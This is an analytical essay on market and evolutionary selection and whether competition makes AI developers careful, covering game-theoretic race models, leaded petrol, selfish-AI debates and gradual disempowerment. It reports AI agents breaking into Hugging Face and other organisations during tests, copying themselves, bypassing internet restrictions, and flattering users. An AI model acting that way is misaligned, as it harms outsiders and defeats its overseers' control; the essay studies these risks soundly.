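Here xᵢ is the market share of type i, and fᵢ is its fitness, the rate at which firms of that type grow. The average fitness, f̄, is the sum of each type's fitness multiplied by its share. A type gains market share if it grows faster than average, and it gains more quickly the further its growth rate is above the average and the larger its share already is. If early-opening bakeries have a fifth of a town's bread trade and grow by 10 per cent a year while the whole trade grows by 4 per cent, their share rises by 0.2 × 0.06, or 1.2 percentage points a year.

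The equation has no term for the quality of the bread or how well the neighbours sleep. These affect the outcome only if they affect how fast a bakery grows.

Fisher's theorem, which the founders of effective accelerationism used against regulation, follows from this equation in its simplest form. If each type's fitness is constant, the average changes at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)²

The right side is the variance of fitness, which measures how much fitness differs between types. It is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so average fitness keeps rising until only equally fit types remain.

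The equation holds only if each type copies itself faithfully, selection alone changes the shares, and no type's fitness depends on how common the others are or on changing surroundings. If fitness does change, the right side gains a second term, Σ xᵢ × dfᵢ/dt, which can be negative and larger in size than the first. Ronald Fisher knew when he published the theorem in 1930 that a species' surroundings could get worse as it multiplied. In 1972 the population geneticist George Price showed that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, with the surroundings held fixed.

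Even where all the conditions hold, selection increases the average rate of spread, not necessarily human welfare. Cigarette brands could meet the conditions quite well. More smokers would die as the best-selling brands displaced the others and average growth rose.

### When success depends on what others do

A firm's fitness is rarely fixed, because its earnings depend on its rivals. Suppose a market contains careful firms, which test their products thoroughly, and hasty firms, which don't. Each firm meets rivals at random. A careful firm earns 3 against another careful firm, but 0 against a hasty one, which reaches customers first. A hasty firm earns 5 against a careful firm and 1 against another hasty one.

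If a share x of the firms is careful, a careful firm earns 3x on average and a hasty one earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The average over all firms is x × 3x + (1 − x) × (1 + 4x), which simplifies to 1 + 3x − x².

| Share of careful firms | A careful firm earns | A hasty firm earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

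Hasty firms earn more whatever their share of the population, so they take over, and average earnings fall from 2.89 to 1. The surviving firms have beaten their rivals but are much worse off than the firms they replaced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among AI developers, except that here haste spreads through selection, without any firm having to calculate that it is the better choice.

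Fisher's term still raises average earnings, but another term lowers them by more. When nine firms in ten are careful, selection alone would raise the average at a rate of about 0.32, because hasty firms earn more and their share is growing. But that growth also makes the market harsher for every firm, which lowers the average at a rate of about 0.53. The average therefore falls at a rate of about 0.21.

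The example counts only what the firms earn, a limit that pessimists tend to overlook. A price war also lowers the firms' average profit, but it benefits their customers. So changes in profit don't prove that people are better or worse off. The effect on the public depends on what the hasty firms skipped. If they skipped an expensive advertising campaign, the public has lost little, but if they skipped the safety tests, people may be harmed later.

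A small change in the selection environment can also reverse the result. If the law fines hasty firms 2 each time they compete, a hasty firm earns 4x − 1, which is less than the careful firm's 3x as long as any hasty firms remain. Careful firms then take over and average earnings rise to 3, even though the firms' motives and the intensity of competition have not changed.

### What real markets select

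The payoffs above are invented. Economists have also studied which firms survive in practice, and they long thought that productive firms do. But most of them measured productivity by dividing a firm's revenue by its costs, so a firm that charged high prices looked productive.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated productivity from profitability in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied American factories whose products vary little between makers, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice, so they could count each factory's physical output. They found that selection works on profitability, which depends only partly on productivity. Differences in demand between factories mattered more for survival than differences in efficiency.

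Market selection can favour the less productive of two firms. Suppose two concrete plants each spend $11,000 a day. One makes 120 cubic metres, sells them at $90 each, and loses $200 a day. The other makes only 100 cubic metres but can charge $115 each, because it has no competitor nearby and wet concrete doesn't travel well. It makes a profit of $500 a day and survives.

That isn't necessarily a bad result, because builders may gain a good deal from having a plant close by, and the price partly reflects this. But the plant could charge the same price if it had bought up its only neighbour, and its accounts would look the same. A firm profits when customers pay more than the costs it has to bear, whatever their reasons for paying and whoever bears the other costs. Still, Foster and her colleagues found that productivity helped a factory survive, which supports a modest version of the optimists'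 claim.

The replicator equation predicts that better firms will take business from worse ones, so growth is a further test. In *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), Giovanni Dosi and colleagues examined manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity explained only about a fifth of the differences in how fast firms grew. Most of that fifth came from recent improvements in a firm's own productivity, while its productivity relative to rivals explained very little. A productive firm may stay small because its owner prefers it that way or because banks won't lend to it, and a less productive rival may keep customers who don't bother to switch.

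Weak selection counts against both the view that markets eliminate bad firms and the view that careful firms are doomed. Where market shares change slowly and for many reasons, a careful firm may survive for decades, and a legislature has time to notice what is happening.

### Lock-in

Selection can also settle on a worse technology because it came first. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) makes this argument about the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s. Typists learned it because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a different keyboard in 1936 and claimed that people typed faster on it, but hardly anybody switched. David, an economist, concluded that the market had become locked in to an inferior standard.

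W. Brian Arthur (1989) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and 0.1 more with every purchase after that, as makers improve it and more people learn to repair it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3 with every purchase. The first buyer sensibly chooses A, and so does every later buyer, because A keeps improving while B, with no buyers, stays at 4. After 100 purchases A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if people had bought it instead.

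In Arthur's main model, chance determines which of two technologies, A or B, takes over the market. Some buyers prefer A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer thinks their favourite is better by 2, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Sooner or later, one technology will by chance get more than 20 sales ahead. From then on, even buyers who prefer the other one choose it, because its lead outweighs their preference.

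Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the history and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reported that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from a wartime Navy study in which Dvorak was probably involved. A 1956 test for the American government found that typists gained as much from extra practice on QWERTY as from retraining on Dvorak's keyboard. If Dvorak's keyboard was no better than QWERTY, the market's choice of QWERTY was not a mistake.

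Their theoretical reply is that a large mistake gives someone a chance to profit by correcting it. Suppose someone owns technology B in Arthur's example. The first buyer would need a discount of 6 to choose it, the second would need 5.7, and the discounts for the first twenty buyers would total 63. After that B is the better product, while A, which nobody has bought, is still worth 10. The next eighty buyers would pay up to 948 more in total for B than for A, so an investor who foresaw this would spend the 63. Lock-in should therefore persist mainly where the loss is small or where nobody can foresee it.

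This is a good reply, and it probably resolves the typewriter case. But it assumes that technology B has an owner who can collect the later gains, and an unpatented method has no such owner. It also applies only to losses that buyers feel. If technology A harms people who never buy it, the owner of B earns nothing by sparing them that harm.

### Leaded petrol

Both gaps existed with leaded petrol. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Engineers already knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, but anyone could distil it, and each tank needed a lot of it. A few grams of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon of petrol, and General Motors could patent its use.

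Doctors had described lead poisoning since antiquity, and Midgley went to Florida early in 1923 to recover from it. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with violent hallucinations. Several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, when the head of the public health service called a conference. *A "Gift of God"?* (David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, 1985) describes the conference and takes its title from an executive's phrase for the additive.

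A committee of experts then had about seven months to study a few hundred garage workers and drivers. It reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. It also warned that wider use might create hazards it couldn't yet detect, and asked for further research, which the government left largely to the industry. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1930s about nine-tenths of American petrol contained lead.

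Leaded petrol was very fit by the standard of the replicator equation, even though it harmed children, and half a century of competition didn't remove it. To meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, car makers fitted catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so petrol stations had to stock unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the permitted lead in steps, and the last of it disappeared from American road fuel in 1996. The average blood lead level of young American children fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1990, partly because food makers also stopped sealing cans with lead. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

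Defenders of markets can fairly point out that governments could have acted in 1925 and did not. Deliberate decisions can fail in the same way as markets when the evidence is thin and comes from the industry. But the government could return to the question, which refiners had no commercial reason to do.

### Bostrom's two futures

If selection can favour a harmful fuel for fifty years, where might it lead over much longer periods? *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) discusses the "Panglossian view", named after the unfailingly optimistic Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has led from bacteria to people and from caves to hospitals, so we can expect it to go on improving things.

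Bostrom objects, first, that the record of progress may be luck. Even if life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligent beings evolved, all intelligent beings would still live on planets with a record of success. Second, even if past progress was bound to happen, it may not continue. He illustrates this with two futures in which life keeps getting more complex and productive, but everything we value disappears.

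Both futures involve "uploads", computer simulations of individual human brains. In the first, an upload finds it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialised program than to do sums itself. It later buys in language, and then the management of its own life. Uploads that do everything themselves lose business to the others, and human-like minds may eventually vanish from the economy. If they do, and the specialised programs aren't conscious, there will be enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In the second, the workers are still conscious, but the ones that prosper do dull work without a break and never joke, play or fall in love.

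Bostrom thinks people have escaped this kind of pressure only temporarily. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations grow slowly because a child takes years to raise and many people don't want another. An upload could copy itself in moments. If an upload and all its copies each made one copy a week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them within a year, and no economy could grow that fast. Each upload would have to earn enough to cover its running costs or stop running.

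Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as advertisements of ability. A peacock's tail works as an advertisement because only a healthy bird can grow one. But uploads don't need to court mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly instead of inferring them from such displays.

He doesn't predict either future, and he says we have no strong reason to think selection will or won't take this course. That seems right, because nobody knows whether consciousness makes a mind more efficient or merely comes with the way human brains happen to work. The argument is therefore weak as a forecast, but it does show that confidence in the opposite forecast is unjustified, including the accelerationists' confidence that unconscious intelligence would lose out.

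He proposes changing what makes a type fit. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep the valued ones, which would cost less than a ban because the most useful outsourcing would continue. He gives three reasons why a free market wouldn't protect such minds by itself. More productive rivals might rob them or get laws passed in the rivals' favour. These minds' values might drift over the generations. And even if a million people wanted conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, none would pay for it, because each would see that their own contribution made no difference.

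One country couldn't do this alone, because countries that taxed nothing would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. That conclusion depends on how strong selection between countries is. If it is as slow as selection between manufacturers, a country might protect what it values for a long time, but if populations can double in a week, it probably couldn't. One drawback of a singleton is that no rival would be left to show that it had made a mistake.

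### Wild or domesticated?

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied a similar argument to a time much closer to the present in a paper called "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which amount to variation, selection and retention. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different ones, keep and copy those that do well, and base new systems on old ones.

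Hendrycks expects market selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread in ways that leave people worse off, whether or not the harm is intended. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Rivals then copy that agent, and competition also pushes them to stop checking its work.

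In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks offered only verbal arguments for an extreme conclusion, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. He asked for a model with two assumptions. One is that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The other is that people can write contracts that reward an AI for good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in one that shirks.

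A simple model shows that the disagreement depends on how often cheating agents are caught. Suppose companies make one new copy of each honest agent every year. They make 1.2 copies of a cheating agent if nobody catches it, and none if somebody does. If the chance of being caught is p, cheats spread when 1.2 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means when p is below one in six. The model includes Cowen's first assumption, that users won't want cheats, because users drop every one they catch, but cheats can still spread if users catch too few. Hendrycks therefore needs evidence that detection will be poor, and Cowen that it will be good, since the theory of evolution doesn't establish either.

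The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the most thorough reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have mostly chosen gentle and obedient dogs and have killed or separated the ones that bit people. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not anyone does the selecting, but the prediction of selfishness depends on nobody doing it. In biology, an animal counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, copy and withdraw. They are more domesticated than house cats, which mostly choose their own mates.

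Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems evolve in a less Darwinian way than animals. Developers borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can redesign a system in one step, while a species has to change gradually. An AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. That is a fair point about evolution, but it is less reassuring about AI because, as they acknowledge, selfish behaviour could come from some other part of training.

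They also warn that a domesticated system need not be safe, because an army could breed one to kill. The same applies to commercial products. Chemists designed leaded petrol and refiners controlled every litre of it, so it was as domesticated as any product could be, and it served the companies that sold it very well. Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, that competition made flying safer because passengers insisted on it. But passengers are customers who are themselves at risk in a crash, whereas the children who breathed the lead often came from families that had no car.

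The argument resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without people directing it. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three recommend absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry replied that they overstate how close the ecosystem scenario is.

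In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong. Breeders can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may not reveal a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this behaviour didn't evolve, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

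Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. He also denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the eyes fool birds, but fooling a user has no effect on a model's future copies.

That last claim looks too strong. When a company bases its next chatbot on which version people prefer, a model's descendants do depend on how it treats users, and users can prefer a flatterer. Boudry's argument about evolution in the wild is stronger. One reader cited the July attack on Hugging Face against him, but that attack shows agents escaping from a test. Evolution would also need copies that differ from one another, pass on their differences and compete over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational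 risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until they can measure it. The two sides already agree on one policy, since Boudry also endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

He also offers some reassurance from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and viruses often become milder. But parasites are restrained because they depend on their hosts, and one that kills its host too quickly loses its home. If AI systems and the companies that run them stopped depending on people, that restraint would be gone.

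### Markets that no longer need people

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly reliably because they couldn't run without people. A factory needs workers healthy enough to turn up and customers with wages to spend. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to build schools and avoid revolts. If machines can do nearly all of this better and more cheaply, neglecting people will no longer cause a firm or state to fall behind.

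This account doesn't require any AI system to seize power or even to be selfish. A manager replaces the sales staff with AI because a rival has done so, and a minister lets a machine draft the law because it is quicker. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they leave people with less influence over society. In terms of the replicator equation, treating people well used to raise a firm's fitness because the firm needed them, and it stops doing so once the firm no longer needs them.

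The change could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If a newspaper lets an assistant write most of its editorials, it may publish more than its rivals but express views its editors would not have reached themselves. If such newspapers prosper, others will copy them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, questions whether this could disempower everybody. When wages vanish, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are human. They will still decide what to buy, so they will shape what firms and artists produce. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The notes also express doubt that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control,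 provided their systems tell them the truth. The notes estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-behaved AI are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI.

This objection narrows the claim and seems largely right, but it offers most people little reassurance. A market in which only a small group has money will serve that group well. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the country's shares, so if all income came from capital, a cleaner with no savings would depend entirely on what the owners or the government chose to give her.

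*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, says that politics will protect people against this, because they will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Votes do protect people better than goodwill. But Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments respect elections partly because they need voters to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that a government with machines in those roles would find it easier to ignore the result.

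People's ability to defend themselves also depends on the pace of change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because workers losing their livelihoods can strike, riot or elect someone who promises to halt that progress. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow problem leaves time to study it and respond, so most of the work can wait. But strikes stop working once nobody needs the strikers, so the best time to respond may come well before the harm is obvious.

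*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison with oil states as Drago, and says that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend a good deal of their oil money on public jobs, schools and hospitals. Their citizens benefit from this spending but can't insist on it, because they have no way to remove their rulers. Norwegians also share in their country's oil money, but they can vote their government out, and Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil.

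## Does market pressure make AI developers careful?

Customers can leave a company whose products let them down, much as voters can remove a government that neglects them. In September 2026 Huang and Zuckerberg both argued that commercial pressure already gives AI developers good reason to be careful. In the earlier example of careful and hasty firms, a legal fine made haste unprofitable. If Huang and Zuckerberg are right, lost sales would make it unprofitable even without a fine.

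### What Huang and Zuckerberg claimed

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September, Huang said that a company paces itself until it is confident of releasing "something that the market would appreciate", according to CBS News' *Dreamforce 2026 conference kicks off in San Francisco* (2026). His argument can be summarised as the claim that an unsafe product loses customers, though his own words were vaguer. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he considers safety a matter for engineers rather than lawyers, because people build AI systems and can therefore control them.

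Huang called safety "job one" and the choice between speed and safety "a false choice", according to TechRadar's *We're going through a new industrial revolution* (2026). But he also told companies to run as fast as they can and to pause if a product isn't going to be safe. Pausing slows a company down, so speed and safety must sometimes conflict. He seems to mean that the company should decide for itself when to pause. Later that month, he gave stricter advice, according to TechSpot's *Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). A laboratory would still have to admit that it had lost control, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

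Jensen Huang had sounded different in June, when he stressed the need for government regulation and safety standards, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. The two positions are compatible if he thinks existing rules are enough. In July he asked policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). His company, Nvidia, supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a slowdown could cost it sales.

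Zuckerberg's claim is easier to test. He wrote on X, also on 15 September, that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). By alignment he means that an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people expect of it. He predicts that trust and alignment will soon set AI products apart more than any other capability (Asianet Newsable, *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*).

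He also relies on legal liability, as does Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work and wrote that laboratories in democratic countries face "significant liability". Meta's case therefore depends on legal liability as well as market pressure, and evidence that developers are careful could support either explanation.

### When customers can discipline a seller

Market discipline is pressure on a firm to behave well because customers, investors, insurers or courts would otherwise punish it. Customers can apply this pressure only if the harm falls on them, they can see it in time, and the seller is still in business.

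A restaurant that gives its guests food poisoning meets all three conditions. The guests fall ill, they know by the next morning, and they can eat elsewhere next week. But guests may never find out if the cook uses a pan that slowly releases lead. They have little reason to care if the restaurant pours its fat into a neighbour's drain, and they can't punish a food stall that left town overnight.

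Even when all three conditions hold, the punishment can be mild. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Its customers bore much of the harm and knew about it within minutes. The share price fell by more than a third, but nearly all customers stayed, and the price recovered within a year. Switching security systems takes work, and a customer may reasonably expect a company to be more careful after such a mistake.

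Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found a similar pattern after airline crashes in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). An airline's shares fell by about 1 per cent on average after a serious accident, a loss much smaller than the accident's total cost. Passengers hardly reacted before the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, and there was only weak evidence that they reacted afterwards. This evidence suggests that regulators contributed a good deal to making flying safer, an improvement Boudry credits to passengers.

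Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported stronger market discipline in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). When drug and car makers recalled a product, their shareholders lost much more than the recall itself cost. Three years later, other economists re-examined the car recalls and found the evidence much weaker.

Customers also struggle to reward care they can't observe. Suppose thorough testing adds $10 a month to the cost of an AI assistant and spares each user harm worth $15. Users who could recognise the tested product would pay the extra $10. If they can't tell it from an untested one, they will buy the cheaper product, and the careful developer will lose money. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. An independent inspector can help by telling buyers which product is which. Zuckerberg's support for outside evaluators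 therefore fits his argument well, provided the evaluators publish their findings.

AI harms differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions.

| Harm | Does the buyer bear it? | Can the buyer see it in time? | Does the seller survive to be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot flatters a user into a bad investment | Yes | Often not | Yes |
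| An agent helps a swindler empty a stranger's account | No | Yes, but the swindler is pleased | Yes |
| Agents break into another company during a test | Usually not | Only if somebody discloses it | Usually |
| A model helps someone make a contagious virus | Along with everybody else | No | Perhaps not |

Zuckerberg's argument works well for the deleted files. A developer whose agents keep losing customers' work will probably fall behind, and no agency needs to order it to do better. But he wrote about agents that are misaligned "with them", meaning their users, and a swindler also wants an agent that does what he asks. Competition for users can therefore make AI more obedient to its users without making it safer for the people those users harm.

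Customers and outsiders need some of the same protections. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and a method that keeps an agent within its instructions would protect both groups. If customers pay for that method, outsiders benefit without buying anything. But outsiders can't rely on customer demand to protect them from every danger, because a perfectly obedient model would still help a user who wanted to make a virus.

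### A race between careful and hasty developers

Developers respond to customers, but they also want to get ahead of their rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how these pressures combine. In the basic version, two developers race through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize, described as AI supremacy in some field. A careful developer spends money and time on safety precautions in every round. A hasty one skips them and works s times as fast.

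In each round, the developers also earn money from sales, split according to their speed. A hasty developer has probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. It may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing from that round's sales. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, so profitable conduct spreads much as it does under the replicator equation, but with some randomness.

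When the prize is large and close, the money earned on the way hardly matters. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and hasty developers work 1.5 times as fast. Two careful developers finish together and get 50 each. Two hasty ones also share the prize, but they finish in two-thirds of the time. Because Han and colleagues measure gains per round, this makes each share worth 75, or 75 × (1 − p) after allowing for disaster. Both developers are better off being careful if

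50 > 75 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed one-third. For any speed s, the threshold is 1 − 1/s.

Care may still fail to spread, because a hasty developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. That is worth 150 × (1 − p), and the careful developer gets nothing. Han and colleagues compare what each type earns, on average, when it is equally likely to meet either type. Care has the advantage if

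50 + 0 > 150 × (1 − p) + 75 × (1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 0.78. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(3s). The two thresholds divide the possible risks into three zones.

| Risk of disaster | Two careful developers earn, each | Two hasty developers earn, each | A hasty developer earns against a careful one | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | Innovation: haste pays best and spreads |
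| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Dilemma: care pays best, but haste spreads |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Compliance: care pays best and spreads |

Han and colleagues recommend regulation against haste only in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone, forcing developers to slow down would do more harm than good. In the compliance zone, the danger to themselves already makes developers careful. So whether racing AI companies need restraining depends on how much time they save by skipping precautions and how likely disaster is.

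The dilemma zone grows when more developers take part, because the chance that at least one of them is hasty rises. With five developers and the same speed advantage, care spreads only if the risk is above 0.94. The other threshold stays at one-third, so regulation would help at most levels of risk.

### Whose losses count

A one-in-three chance of ruin is a strangely high risk to tolerate. It is tolerable in the model because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. They also tried a version in which a disaster hurts a careful rival, but in a short race the thresholds did not change. Neither version includes people outside the race.

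Their calculation can be extended by supposing that a disaster also causes outsiders a loss of 300. Two careful developers together produce 100, while two hasty ones produce 150 × (1 − p) − 300 × p. Care is then better for developers and outsiders combined once the risk exceeds one in nine (0.11). Care still spreads only above 0.78, because the developers don't bear the extra loss. The dilemma zone therefore runs from 0.11 to 0.78, instead of starting at 0.33. If outsiders also gain from the technology, the lower threshold rises but stays below one-third.

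This is the externality problem again, and it makes Han and colleagues' innovation zone an unsafe guide for technologies that can harm bystanders.

### Does losing customers slow the race?

Huang and Zuckerberg could reply that hasty developers will lose their customers. The model includes this possibility. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that a developer whose haste is exposed loses its sales, because customers won't adopt a product they consider unsafe. But the chance of exposure appears in neither of the two thresholds. When the prize is large and close, it outweighs the sales a developer loses along the way. Han and colleagues found the same result for a short race when exposed developers also lost their sales in later rounds.

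In a long race, sales matter more than the distant prize, and exposure becomes the main restraint on developers. If exposure is likely enough, they take precautions even without a rule. Zuckerberg's claim is therefore plausible for companies that expect to compete for customers for decades, but much less so for companies that expect one of them to pull decisively ahead in a year or two.

Amodei thinks AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, which would make the race short. Zuckerberg says Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing towards such self-improvement. The two may disagree about market pressure partly because they disagree about what the companies are racing for.

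The model assumes that a developer can win the prize even after losing its customers. This is unrealistic if the prize is future sales, since a company that nobody trusts will struggle to make those sales. But ordinary customers have less power to withhold the prize if it is an AI system that can improve itself, or one that an army wants.

Long races can even produce too much caution, by the model's standard. In one example from Han and colleagues, sales are worth 4 a round and precautions cost each developer 1. Two careful developers earn 1 each per round, while two hasty ones earn 2 × (1 − p) each if nobody exposes them, where p is the risk. Haste is more profitable for both until the risk reaches one-half, but developers who start carefully and then copy their rival's last move already have the advantage once it exceeds one-quarter. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking between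 those two levels, though their advice again considers only the developers.

Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because the hasty developer is already ahead by the time the other responds. This matters for companies that promise to be careful only as long as their competitors are. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised such promises at Dreamforce, saying there should be "no qualifier" on a company's responsibility, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidias Huang diverges with CEOs of Anthropic, OpenAI on AI safety* (2026).

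Cimpeanu and colleagues found a more hopeful result when they changed who competes with whom. Putting developers on a grid, where each competes with four neighbours, made hardly any difference. But haste became much less common in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have only a few. In such a network, a regulator might influence the whole industry by persuading the best-connected developers. However, the simulations used at least 100 developers, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Nearly all of those companies compete with one another, which looks more like the original race.

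Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that punishing every hasty developer reduces haste in the dilemma zone but also suppresses useful innovation elsewhere. Letting developers promise to be careful, and punishing only those who break the promise, works better in the model. This method depends on the punishment, because a promise that a company can withdraw when a rival catches up does little to reassure anybody.

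### What customers punished in 2025

The model can't show which zone AI developers are in, because a real company's accounts don't show its speed advantage or its risk of disaster. The developers' conduct offers some evidence about whether customers restrain them.

An OpenAI release in April 2025 supports Zuckerberg's argument. The company updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version agreed with users so readily that many complained. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users could see the fault, and the company had an obvious reason to correct it.

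In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some users may only have liked its style. But users who object to crude flattery may still pay for a subtler kind, so giving them what they want will not always be good for them.

Customers were also forgiving when other people were the targets. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Within a week the American defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably been negotiating it for some time, so the episode doesn't prove they were indifferent to the posts, but it shows that a company can misbehave very publicly without immediately losing a large customer.

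### Pledges, incidents and pauses in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This is the clearest evidence on record that competition can weaken caution. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, so on Zuckerberg's theory it had more to lose than most developers. It could argue that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful company. That may be true, but a developer in Han and colleagues' dilemma zone would conclude the same.

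In the spring and summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission during tests. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

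These cases do not fit the conditions for market discipline well. The agents were still being tested, so no customer had bought the service that caused the harm. Customers also could not react until someone told them, which took up to three months in Anthropic's case. Huang's advice not to release an unsafe product would not have prevented the attacks either, because they happened before any release.

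The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some external tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

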